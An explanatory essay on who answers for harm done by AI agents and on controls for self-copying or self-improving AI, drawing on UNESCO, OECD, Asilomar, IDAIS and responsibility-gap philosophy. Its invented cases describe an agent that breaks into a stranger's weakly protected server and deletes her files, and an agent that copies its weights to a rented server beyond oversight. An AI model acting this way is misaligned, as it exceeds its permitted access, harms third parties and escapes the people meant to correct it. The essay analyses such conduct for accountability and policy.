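# Responsibility for AI errors, and security control of AI that can copy or improve itself

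## What the two principles say and the terms they use

Two rules recur in published statements on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). One holds a person or organisation responsible for whatever an AI system does. The other requires strict safety and control measures for AI that can copy itself or rapidly improve itself. A United Nations agency, groups of governments, scientists and industry associations have written versions of one or both since 2017, and these versions differ more than their similar wording suggests.

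An invented case shows where both principles apply. A travel agency runs an AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an account. A clerk tells the agent to collect hotel prices from several hundred websites. Partway through, the agent runs out of disk space. It finds a server on the internet with a weak password, logs in, deletes some large files to make room and continues collecting prices. The server belongs to a dentist unknown to the agency, and the deleted files were her patients' X-rays. She wants to know who will pay for the damage and who can stop the agent.

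The agent has a developer, a deployer and a user. The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model or builds the system around it. The deployer uses the system in its own service or operations, as the travel agency did. The user is the person who gives the system its task, in this case the clerk. In practice, these roles are often shared or combined. One company may train the model while another builds the agent, which makes both developers, and a company that builds an agent for its own operations is both developer and deployer.

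### Who has to answer

In 2021 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its paragraph on human oversight asks governments to ensure that ethical and legal responsibility can always be assigned to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", at any stage of a system's life and when somebody seeks a remedy. A legal entity is an organisation that the law treats as a person, such as a company. The word "existing" matters because a parliament could in theory create a new kind of legal entity for AI systems themselves. Someone harmed by an AI system could then sue it, but the system would own nothing. UNESCO rejected this option in a later paragraph on legislation, which keeps ultimate responsibility with natural or legal persons and says AI systems should not get legal personality.

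The Recommendation gives little detail on which person has to answer for an AI error. Responsibility should fall on the people and organisations involved according to their role. In the dentist's case, the developer, the agency and the clerk may each bear some responsibility, but the Recommendation doesn't set their shares. UNESCO left governments to write or clarify the rules on liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty for it.

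The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019 and updated them in May 2024. Under its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, those who develop, deploy or operate AI should be accountable for its proper functioning "based on their roles, the context, and consistent with the state of the art". The last phrase limits that accountability. If no developer yet knew how to keep agents out of badly protected servers, the developer in the dentist's case could argue that it had met the principle, even though the dentist would still have no X-rays.

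The OECD attached two practical duties to the principle. The first is traceability, which requires keeping track of the data, processes and decisions behind a system so that people can analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. The second is managing risk in every phase of the system's life, including after release. For the travel agency, traceability means keeping a log from which an investigator could reconstruct how the agent reached the dentist's server and what it did there.

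### Four senses of responsibility

People use "responsible" for several different relations between a person and a harm, which the OECD tried to separate in its explanation of the principle. It describes accountability as the expectation that somebody can give the reasons for a decision and will act to get a better outcome next time. Liability refers to adverse legal consequences. Responsibility can mean either a causal link or a moral expectation. That makes four senses, and the dentist's case has a different answer under each.

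The loss of the X-rays had many causes. The agent deleted them, but the clerk had set the task, the agency had given the agent an open internet connection, the developer had trained the model, and the dentist had picked a weak password. We can call the agent responsible in this causal sense, as we would call a burst pipe responsible for a flood, but doing so settles very little.

We usually blame people only if they knew, or should have known, what could happen and could have prevented it. The clerk asked for hotel prices and had no reason to expect a break-in. The agency seems more blameworthy if it ignored a warning about unrestricted internet access, and so does the developer if its own tests had shown agents using other people's servers without permission. If there was no such warning and no such test result, there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

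Even if nobody is to blame, somebody may still owe the dentist money. In many countries, employers pay for damage that their staff do in the course of their work, whether or not the employers did anything wrong. A legal system could make the agency pay for damage its software does in a similar way, or make the developer pay instead.

Besides compensation, she may want to know whether the agent copied the X-rays before it deleted them and whether it still has her password. Whoever has to give an account must explain what happened, show the records and say what will change. The agency can produce the agent's log, but the developer would have to explain how it trained and tested the model.

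An answerable party is the person or organisation that must explain an AI system's conduct and compensate for its consequences. The term does not imply blame. The UNESCO and OECD principles are probably most workable when read this way, because a government can then name an answerable party in advance instead of waiting to establish fault.

### Errors and misuse

The harm to the dentist was an error because nobody who built the system, ran it or gave it a task had intended it. If the clerk had told the agent to wreck the dentist's server out of spite, that would have been deliberate misuse, and the clerk would clearly be to blame. Other kinds of responsibility would not all fall on the clerk, since the developer might still have to explain why its agent carried out such an instruction. Some cases are mixed. If an outsider plants hidden instructions on a hotel's website and the agent follows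 them, the outsider has misused the agent, but for the agency and the clerk it has malfunctioned.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference of AI researchers and industry leaders, covers errors and misuse together. Under principle 9, designers and builders of advanced AI are "stakeholders in the moral implications of their use, misuse, and actions". This is weaker than UNESCO's rule because it gives them an interest in the outcome and a responsibility to shape it, but does not oblige anyone to pay for damage or explain it.

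Bas Steunebrink, a participant who worked at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, thought the principle also named the wrong people. His conference slides, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017), include his comments on a draft of the list. He objected that the principle left out those who teach a system after others have built it. He thought these teachers carried the greater responsibility, along with the institutions that accredit, manage and monitor them. The organisers kept the sentence as it was. His objection is somewhat persuasive in the dentist's case, where the developer may have adjusted the model for months after the first training run and the agency may have added instructions.

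### AI that copies or improves itself

The Asilomar list also contains an early and much-cited version of the second rule, and a few definitions help in reading it. Model weights are the file of learned numbers that define a model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The agent in the dentist's server did not do this, since it stored its price data on her disk but its weights stayed where they were. Self-improvement means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems. It becomes recursive when the improved systems carry out the next round. Security control means the measures people take beforehand to limit where a system can run, what it can reach, and who can copy or stop it.

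Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" if this could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". "Quality" refers to improvement and "quantity" to copying.

The sentence had at least three versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drew up a first list from existing reports, surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. Small groups at the conference then proposed changes, and everyone registered their support for each version of each principle. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants, though this measures agreement at only one conference.

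Steunebrink quoted two of the earlier wordings. Under the first, humans should be the primary designers of AI systems, and any system that wrote or changed algorithms, including its own, had to do so in a way that "retains verifiable safety of the full new system". The second, which he labelled "New", was close to the final wording. It added self-replication, dropped the requirement of verifiable safety, and covered systems that might lead to "exponentially increasing quality or quantity". Before the vote, somebody inserted "recursively" and replaced "exponentially" with "rapidly".

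Replacing "exponentially" with "rapidly" changes what the principle covers. Exponential growth means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If one system copies itself every week and each copy does the same, there are 2ⁿ copies after n weeks, or about a thousand after ten weeks and a million after twenty. A system that doubled its numbers once a decade would also grow exponentially, so the draft would have covered it, but the final text probably does not. An agent that set up 5,000 copies in one afternoon and then stopped would fall under "rapidly" but arguably not under "exponentially". The organisers' change therefore extended the principle to sudden jumps but removed a test that could be calculated.

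Their account of the drafting gives no reason for the change. One guess is that the participants disagreed about speed and found a vaguer word easier to agree on. The Future of Life Institute's conference schedule lists Steunebrink and several others on a panel about whether recursive self-improvement would bring a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

Steunebrink called the approach in the first draft "wrong and unsafe", and he thought the second still missed what he saw as the crux, getting an AI to understand how a chain of actions ends in a breach of ethics. His objections rested on the argument that a controller must be at least as powerful as what it controls, so an AI far more powerful than humans can only control itself. The premise looks too strong, since a prison guard need not be stronger than the prisoner. It is more plausible for an AI that could persuade its guards to release it.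 Even on his account, outside control matters for a time, because people must finish teaching the AI before it becomes able to stop them from switching it off.

A more practical weakness is the word "designed" in principle 22. The developer designed the dentist's agent to carry out office tasks, so the principle, read literally, would not apply if the agent copied itself to another machine.

A group of scientists closed this gap seven years later at the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS brings together researchers from China and Western countries. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". AI Safety in China, a newsletter, counted 24 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey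 Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The red line applies to what a system can do, whether or not its makers intended it. It covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so an agent could not avoid it by training a new system instead of copying itself.

The signatories also say that developers bear the burden of demonstrating convincingly that their systems will not cross the line. A separate red line covers AI that can carry out cyberattacks on its own and cause serious financial losses. The break-in at the dentist's practice may or may not fit that description.

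The statement does not define approval. An engineer who reads the plan for a new training run line by line has approved it, but so, in a sense, has one who clicks "yes" on the fortieth request of the day. "Assistance" requires a little more, since a person has to take some part in the work, but the statement sets no minimum for that part.

### One code with both rules

Russia's code of AI ethics comes close to containing both principles. HSE University, whose experts helped draft the code, says the country's Alliance in the field of Artificial Intelligence developed it with a government analytical centre and the economics ministry. Joining is voluntary, and the code covers only civilian uses.

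The *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021) is more direct about responsibility than the OECD. Article 3.2 says that nobody should delegate responsibility for the consequences of a decision to an AI system, and that a person or legal entity "must always be responsible". It makes no allowance for the state of the art. The article also encourages those involved to work out each participant's share of responsibility. The code lists eight kinds of participant, from developers and data providers to people who draft technical standards, plus anyone else whose actions can affect the result. In the dentist's case, the code requires some person or legal entity to be responsible but does not specify which.

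The second rule is harder to find. Article 2.9 has the heading "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems), but the two sentences beneath it are instead about universal or "strong" AI, a term that usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Under the first, developers and others should cooperate in identifying ways to create such AI and in preventing the threats it may carry. Under the second, its use "should be under the control of the state". Copying does not appear in the code. State control also differs from security control as defined above, because it determines who has authority over a technology, and a ministry could hold that authority without any technical limit on where the system runs. A later English edition, the *AI Ethics Code* (2023), changed "strong" to "general" and used the vaguer wording that the state should control "issues concerning"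 the use of such AI.

The code had already been criticized in Russia as vague. In TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, Ludmila Bogatyreva, who ran the digital solutions department at the agency Polylog, noted that the code's article on supervision applies where "reasonably applicable" and questioned what the criteria for that would be.

### How the two principles connect

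A person can answer for a system only while someone can still find it and stop it. Suppose that the dentist's agent, like many commercial ones, sends its requests to a model on the developer's computers. The agency can shut down its program, the developer can cut off access to the model, and both have records to show her. Now suppose that the agent had obtained its own weights and started a second copy on a rented server abroad. The agency could still pay for the X-rays, but it would have no log of what the copy did the following week, so it could not explain those actions or promise her that the break-ins were over. The OECD placed the two ideas next to each other for AI in general. Under its principle 1.4, which LexBlog reprints directly above the one on accountability, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Control also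 depends on responsibility, because an off switch protects the dentist only if a particular person has the duty to press it.

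## Why the AI system itself is not held responsible

The agent picked out the dentist's server, logged in and deleted her X-rays. No human chose any of those steps, so she could reasonably ask why nobody holds the agent itself responsible. Most philosophers who have written about such cases think blaming a machine makes no sense. Some add that blaming the people around it may be unfair too, which would leave a responsibility gap.

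### Matthias and the learning machine

The argument for such a gap goes back to Matthias (2004). *The responsibility gap* starts from the usual condition for blame, that a person knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. This condition explains how we divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer hands over control by giving the owner a manual that explains what the machine will do. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because buyers don't expect candles to explode.

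A machine that learns disrupts this division. Matthias gives the example of a lift system in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer's algorithm was sound, but the system had changed its own settings since installation, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the wait. Better programming would not have removed the risk, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

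Matthias finds a similar loss of control in other techniques. A programmer can read and fix rules she wrote line by line, but the knowledge in a neural network is stored in a large set of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A software agent also works out of its maker's sight, so the maker may learn of a fault too late to step in. He concludes that in a growing class of cases nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to be blamed for them. He doesn't expect society to give these machines up, because it needs them for tasks that simpler programs cannot do.

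The argument only partly fits the dentist's case. Unlike the lift's settings, the weights of her agent's model probably stayed fixed after release, so the developer could have tested the exact model the travel agency used. But no set of tests covers every badly protected server on the internet, and the clerk was not watching while the agent worked.

Matthias also treats moral blame and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. He describes a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm through no fault of the technician steering it, and he notes that society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. The dentist could be compensated in the same way, even if Matthias is right that no one is to blame.

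### Sparrow and the robot on trial

Matthias focused on human responsibility and said little about blaming the machine. Sparrow (2007) considered both in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

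The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers accepted that risk. The more a system decides from its own experience, the less its programmers' choices explain what it does. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. The case for holding the commanding officer responsible seems stronger, since an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be punished for a decision the officer did not make.

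Sparrow considers several ways to punish a machine, including docking any wages it earned, restraining it and destroying it. He argues that none of these counts as punishment unless the machine suffers, and suffers in such a way that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition. A machine that did would also defeat the purpose of building it. Armies want robots so that they can avoid risking soldiers' lives, and losing a robot that could suffer as people do would be like losing a soldier.

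Sparrow thinks that if nobody is held responsible for the deaths, the army treats its enemies like vermin and breaks a basic condition of just war. But if the army holds the officer responsible, it punishes him for something he did not control. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

He suspects that requiring a human to approve each attack would only delay the problem. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio link. Even a pilot who presses the button may rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

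It is hard to say how much of this applies to present-day agents. Sparrow accepts that commanders can be held responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He worries about machines that, like child soldiers, make real decisions but are too immature to be held responsible for them. Whether the dentist's agent is such a machine depends on what makes a decision one's own, which Sparrow leaves open.

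A volunteer might fill the gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This would make clear who had to answer, but volunteering for blame does not make someone deserve it, so the volunteer is more like a loan guarantor than a culprit. That may be enough for the dentist, since she would have someone who must answer for the error.

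### Danaher and the wish to punish

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) separates the question of who pays from the question of whom to punish. Danaher thinks governments can solve the first fairly easily, through a public compensation fund or strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Punishment is harder because it is supposed to fall on someone who deserves it.

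Danaher cites psychological experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and fit the penalty to how blameworthy the offender was. As robots cause more harm, he expects people to look for a culprit and often find none. On his view, a person deserves punishment only for intended harm, recklessness or gross negligence. A robot probably lacks the mental states that blame requires. Its designers neither wanted nor expected what it did, and any remaining blame is spread thinly across a large team.

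A strict believer in retribution could reply that nothing has gone wrong here, since no guilty person has escaped punishment. Danaher concedes this, but he worries about what people will do when they want to punish someone and no one is guilty. They may make a scapegoat of a programmer, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. After a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

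Companies could also exploit this wish by steering blame towards the machine. Danaher describes a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer could use such findings to build a robot that attracts the blame the manufacturer deserves. This seems to me one of the better reasons not to treat the AI as the culprit, because it doesn't depend on any view about machine minds.

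One reply, *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), tries to show that the intuitions behind the wish for retribution are unreliable and so cannot justify punishing anyone for a robot's conduct. If that is right, nobody needs to find a culprit for the dentist's sake, though the argument would not have protected the vans.

### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that there are at least four gaps and that Matthias and Sparrow described only one, which it calls the culpability gap. Its example is an avoidable crash involving an automated car. The driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers and several public agencies may all have contributed, and other drivers supplied the data from which the system learned. Each can honestly say that they could not have predicted or prevented the crash. This problem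 of many hands arose in large organisations long before AI, but AI makes it worse.

In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own actions to each other. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell her patient why she reached a diagnosis. This can happen even when she has done nothing wrong and the diagnosis is correct.

Public bodies owe citizens explanations, and when they cannot give them there is a public accountability gap. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors were unable or unwilling to explain its mistakes. Even a simple program that does not learn can create this gap if the contractor keeps it secret.

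The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that protecting users' privacy is somebody else's job.

Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. An insurer could pay the dentist in full without telling her why the agent entered her server, and the developer could fully explain the break-in but still refuse to pay. The active gap probably matters most for protecting the next dentist, because somebody at the agency should have asked what the agent could reach.

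### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. We do something similar with children. When a four-year-old breaks a window, we explain, scold her gently and move the ball out of reach. We don't conclude that responsibility has vanished because she cannot be blamed like an adult. People could likewise correct an AI agent, restrict it and demand explanations from its developer. This approach works well for accountability but less well for blame, because correcting the machine will not satisfy someone who wants a culprit.

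Kiener (2025) thinks the problem is too much responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. The dentist would then have several people to complain to and would have to choose among them. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the disagreement to an older one about how far responsibility depends on reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards people who harm or help us. The new technology cannot settle that older disagreement.

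Other critics ask why a gap would matter. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenged those who fear such gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they matter. One common answer is that people who can always escape blame will take less care. This is a serious worry, but a government can give firms a reason to be careful by making them pay for harm, whether or not they deserve blame.

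Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. We accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and have limited the danger to each individual. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that its meaning for AI is in dispute. The objection has some force, but it may not hold once the technology matures.

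Danaher later welcomed some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* starts from situations in which competing moral demands make every option partly wrong, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last hospital bed. Handing such a choice to a machine could spare someone a heavy burden. This argument doesn't excuse the dentist's agent, because it faced no such dilemma when it deleted her files.

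### Whether deploying the system is the real fault

A more direct way to deny the gap is to blame whoever decided to release an unpredictable system for that decision. Danaher finds this unfair if the designers could not reasonably have expected the system's behaviour. He adds that we do not treat the makers of other useful devices this way. The reply is stronger in one version of the dentist's case than in another.

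Suppose that no AI agent had ever entered a stranger's computer, that months of testing had shown no sign of it and that no researcher had raised the possibility. The developer and the agency knew only that an agent might do something odd. That isn't enough to blame them. If it were, they would be to blame for every possible accident, and a developer that tested for months would be as much to blame as one that tested for an afternoon. In this case Matthias's gap looks real, although the law could still order one of them to pay.

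Suppose another company had reported a month earlier that the same model had logged in to somebody's server and deleted files, and the agency had read the report but still left its agent with unrestricted internet access. We would blame the agency even though it did not know which server would be next, just as we blame a driver who speeds past a school without knowing which child might step into the road.

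Matthias anticipated an appeal to statistics and dismissed it in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, he says, that is no guarantee against errors, so it does not help in assigning responsibility. I think this is the weakest step in his argument, because carelessness is largely a matter of ignoring odds. If an agent breaks into a server in one task out of 10,000 and the agency runs 500 tasks a day, the agency should expect about 18 break-ins a year:

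500 × 365 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 18

Nobody can say which tasks will go wrong, but the agency can predict fairly well how many will go wrong each year and decide whether to accept that number.

The gap therefore shrinks as incidents become known, and it shrinks faster if companies publish their incidents and read about each other's. A company that avoids reading such reports should not benefit from its ignorance, because the usual test includes what it ought to have known.

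People who foresee a harm are not always to blame for it. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, which meant more false alarms. They knew that some healthy people would get a terrifying diagnosis, but missing real cancers would have been worse. The travel agency would have trouble making a similar argument about hotel prices.

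### Making the AI a legal person

Courts fine companies and order them to pay damages, even though a company cannot suffer. A parliament could in principle give AI systems the same legal status, the option UNESCO rejected.

Most countries do not recognize AI systems as legal persons. Solicitors Journal wrote in 2026 that AI agents cannot own property, enter contracts in their own right or be held liable. Courts look instead to the people and companies that designed, deployed or benefited from the software. California also bars defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

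The European Parliament came closest to holding AI systems themselves responsible. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, it asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These "electronic persons" would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund among the options.

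In 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission. They thought that it overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personality suited a robot. Treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, and treating it like a company would not work because people represent and direct a company. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

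The comparison with companies supports the critics of AI personhood more than its defenders. Fining a company works because shareholders lose money and directors may lose their jobs, which gives both a reason to prevent the next offence. An AI person with no people inside it would have nobody to respond to a fine in this way. Even for companies, the public often finds fines unsatisfying. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted individual bankers punished and did not think fining the banks was enough.

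In the US, Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property.

Refusing AI systems legal personhood has a legal drawback. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, concluded in July 2026 that the rules that make employers liable for harm caused by their staff are difficult to apply directly to AI systems, according to Solicitors Journal. A legislature can address this with a separate rule for deployers, without making AI systems legal persons.

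### What suing an AI would achieve

Suppose the dentist could sue the agent and won a $90,000 judgment. The agent has no bank account, so she would collect nothing. If the law made the agent the only defendant, the agency and the developer would also avoid a debt that one of them might otherwise have had to pay.

Supporters answer that the law could require every AI person to carry insurance or to hold money of its own, perhaps from its earnings or from a deposit by its maker. Either would help the dentist. But in practice the money would come from the agency or the developer, either directly or out of income the agent would otherwise have earned for them. A required fund of $20,000 would leave her $70,000 short, and if the fund were large enough to cover her loss, she could have got the same money from the firms directly. Personhood would mainly limit how much the firms can lose.

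Insurance is a better idea, and it also gives the agency, rather than the AI, a reason to prevent harm. An insurer can charge more for an agent with unrestricted internet access, so the agency can save money by restricting that access. The AI doesn't have to be a legal person for this to work, just as many countries require insurance for cars without making cars legal persons.

The best argument for personhood is probably convenience. The dentist would have one defendant with a registered name and would not need to work out whether the developer or the agency was at fault. A register of deployed agents and their insurers would give her much the same benefit, because the insurer could pay her first and argue with the firms afterwards.

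Deterrence is a bigger problem than payment. Fines deter people because they have other uses for their money, but an agent that collects hotel prices has no use for money. The developer could train it to avoid penalties, but a model that has only learned to weigh a $1,000 fine against the gain might still break into a server when the files seemed worth more. It would be more obvious to train the agent to stay out of other people's servers, which doesn't require a court. Deleting the agent would achieve little while the developer can start another from the same weights.

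It is unclear what the defendant would be. It could be the weights, but they may serve thousands of other customers, and punishing them would hurt customers who had nothing to do with the dentist. It could be the program that ran that afternoon, but that program has already stopped, so punishing it would not affect anyone. It could also be the agent as the travel agency set it up, with the agency's own instructions and permissions.

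It is still useful for investigators to establish what an agent did. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a method that grades how much each agent in a group contributed to an accident and separately checks whether the agent broke a rule assigned to it. The results are meant to inform human and legal judgement. If an agent broke a rule, its owners learn what to repair, but they still have to pay for the X-rays.

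## How responsibility gets lost between developer, deployer and user

Half a dozen firms can be involved in building and running one business AI agent. When the agent causes harm, each firm may be able to show that it followed usual practice, and the victim may find none clearly at fault. This is the problem of many hands, which also made it hard to blame anyone for the automated car's crash.

### From government offices to software

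Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision, or the organisation as a whole, which lets each member off lightly. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He would ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether that official acted willingly. An official might dispute the first point by saying that somebody else would have signed the order anyway, or the second by saying that nobody told her what the order was for.

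According to a review of Thompson's *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson places most of the responsibility on the people who design an institution. Low-level officials keep some, and he judges them by what an average official could have done in the same circumstances.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named the problem of "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, examines how machine learning has changed each barrier.

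Ordinary software already had the problem of many hands. No single person in a company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts, and the finished program depends on other companies' programs and on hardware that may be faulty. Machine learning adds the people who collect the data, define the task, train the model and choose which version to release. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, which involved many people too.

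The barrier Nissenbaum called "bugs" is the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody has to answer for. Machine learning makes this excuse more believable because people expect a statistical model to be wrong sometimes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Out of 1,000 patients, about 60 would get a wrong result. The developer could describe all of these errors as expected, even though somebody decided that 94% accuracy was good enough for release.

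Nissenbaum's next barrier is blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The last is ownership without liability, where software companies claim strong property rights over their products but use licence terms to deny responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems, citing trade secrecy. They say others blame users for misusing a product whose design or instructions were misleading, and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

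These barriers depend partly on what a profession tolerates. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists treated discrimination by their models as a fault to correct, when they could have dismissed it as another unavoidable error. Developers now find such discrimination harder to excuse.

### What each firm can see

Software companies in 1996 mostly delivered a finished product that ran on the customer's own machines. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a different arrangement, in which each supplier keeps running its own part. A customer sends data to the provider's computers and gets an answer back, and the provider can change the model at any time. For example, one company sold universities exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. If the facial recognition worked badly for some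 groups of students, the monitoring would too. A student who complained would go to the university, which had no access to the model.

A purchasing agent might have six parties behind it. The first three in this table are all developers in the sense used so far.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, updates and the retirement of old versions | Test results and known weaknesses | What most customers do with the model |
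| Firm that adapts the model | Extra training for one trade | The usual documents and mistakes of that trade | The original training, and much of what an update changed |
| Firm that builds the agent | Instructions, tools and the points where the agent stops for approval | How the parts fit together | How each customer sets permissions from day to day |
| Tool supplier | One function, such as making payments | Whether a request has the correct form | Why the agent made the request |
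| Deployer | Permissions, staffing and whether to use the agent at all | Its own business and what a mistake would cost | Weaknesses that its suppliers have found |
| User | The task, and sometimes a final yes or no | The case in hand | Almost everything behind the screen |

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find much the same split in a simpler chain. They worry particularly about the firms in the middle, because these are often smaller and less technically capable than the model developer, yet they prepare the model for the setting in which it can do harm. They give three reasons why a business may never hear about a risk in the agent it uses. A supplier may keep the risk secret for commercial reasons, a supplier may not have noticed it, or the risk may exist only once the parts are working together, so no supplier has anything to disclose.

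A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the firm's "accountability horizon". Even a customer that studied a model carefully before buying access may not notice when the provider updates it, or may lack the skill to test it again.

The providers also have most of the bargaining power. A large provider has many customers and can do without any one of them, so it can offer standard terms that reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and deny responsibility for the results. This makes Nissenbaum's last barrier higher than it was in 1996, when a company that sold software on a disk could disclaim liability for it but couldn't then change the customer's copy.

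It is hard to say how common chains of this length are. Cobbe and colleagues base their argument on how companies sell AI services and do not count cases. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says researchers have still documented relatively little about the relationships between the firms involved.

### A false invoice

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and prepares the payments. A fraudster posing as the company's timber supplier sends the agent an invoice for $48,000 and claims in a letter that the supplier has changed banks. The agent prepares the payment, a clerk approves it, and the company loses the money.

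Two changes earlier in the year had made this possible. In March, after customers complained about unnecessary questions, the model developer released a new version that asked fewer of them. The old version usually stopped when the bank details on an invoice differed from those on file, but the new one tended to accept a plausible letter explaining the difference.

In April the furniture maker's finance manager allowed the agent to edit supplier records, because staff were spending hours updating addresses. The permission also covered bank details. When the false invoice arrived in May, the agent entered the fraudster's account number in the timber supplier's record.

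On the last afternoon before a public holiday, the clerk had an hour to approve 90 payments, or 40 seconds for each. Her screen showed a green tick beside any invoice whose account number matched the supplier's record. The agent had just changed the supplier's record to the account number on this invoice, so the invoice got a tick.

Each party can truthfully describe its own part as ordinary. The model developer improved its product on nearly every test and had never heard of the furniture maker. The firm that had adapted the model for accounting repeated its usual tests on 2,000 invoices after the update, and the scores went up, but hardly any of those invoices were false. The firm that built the agent supplied it with editing permission switched off. The payment company checked that the account existed and sent the money as instructed. The finance manager removed a bottleneck, and the clerk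 followed the procedure and saw a tick.

Some invented numbers show how ordinary changes can add up to a large one. Before March, let the model miss 5% of false invoices, the comparison with the supplier's record miss 10% of those that got past the model, and the clerk miss half of the rest. The share of false invoices that the company paid would be

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0025

or one in 400. By May the model misses 20%. The comparison misses everything that gets past the model, since the agent rewrites the record, and the hurried clerk misses 90%:

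0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.18

The company now pays almost one in five false invoices, 72 times the old rate. No single party caused the whole increase. The largest single change was tenfold, and it came from a permission that looked like a routine clerical matter.

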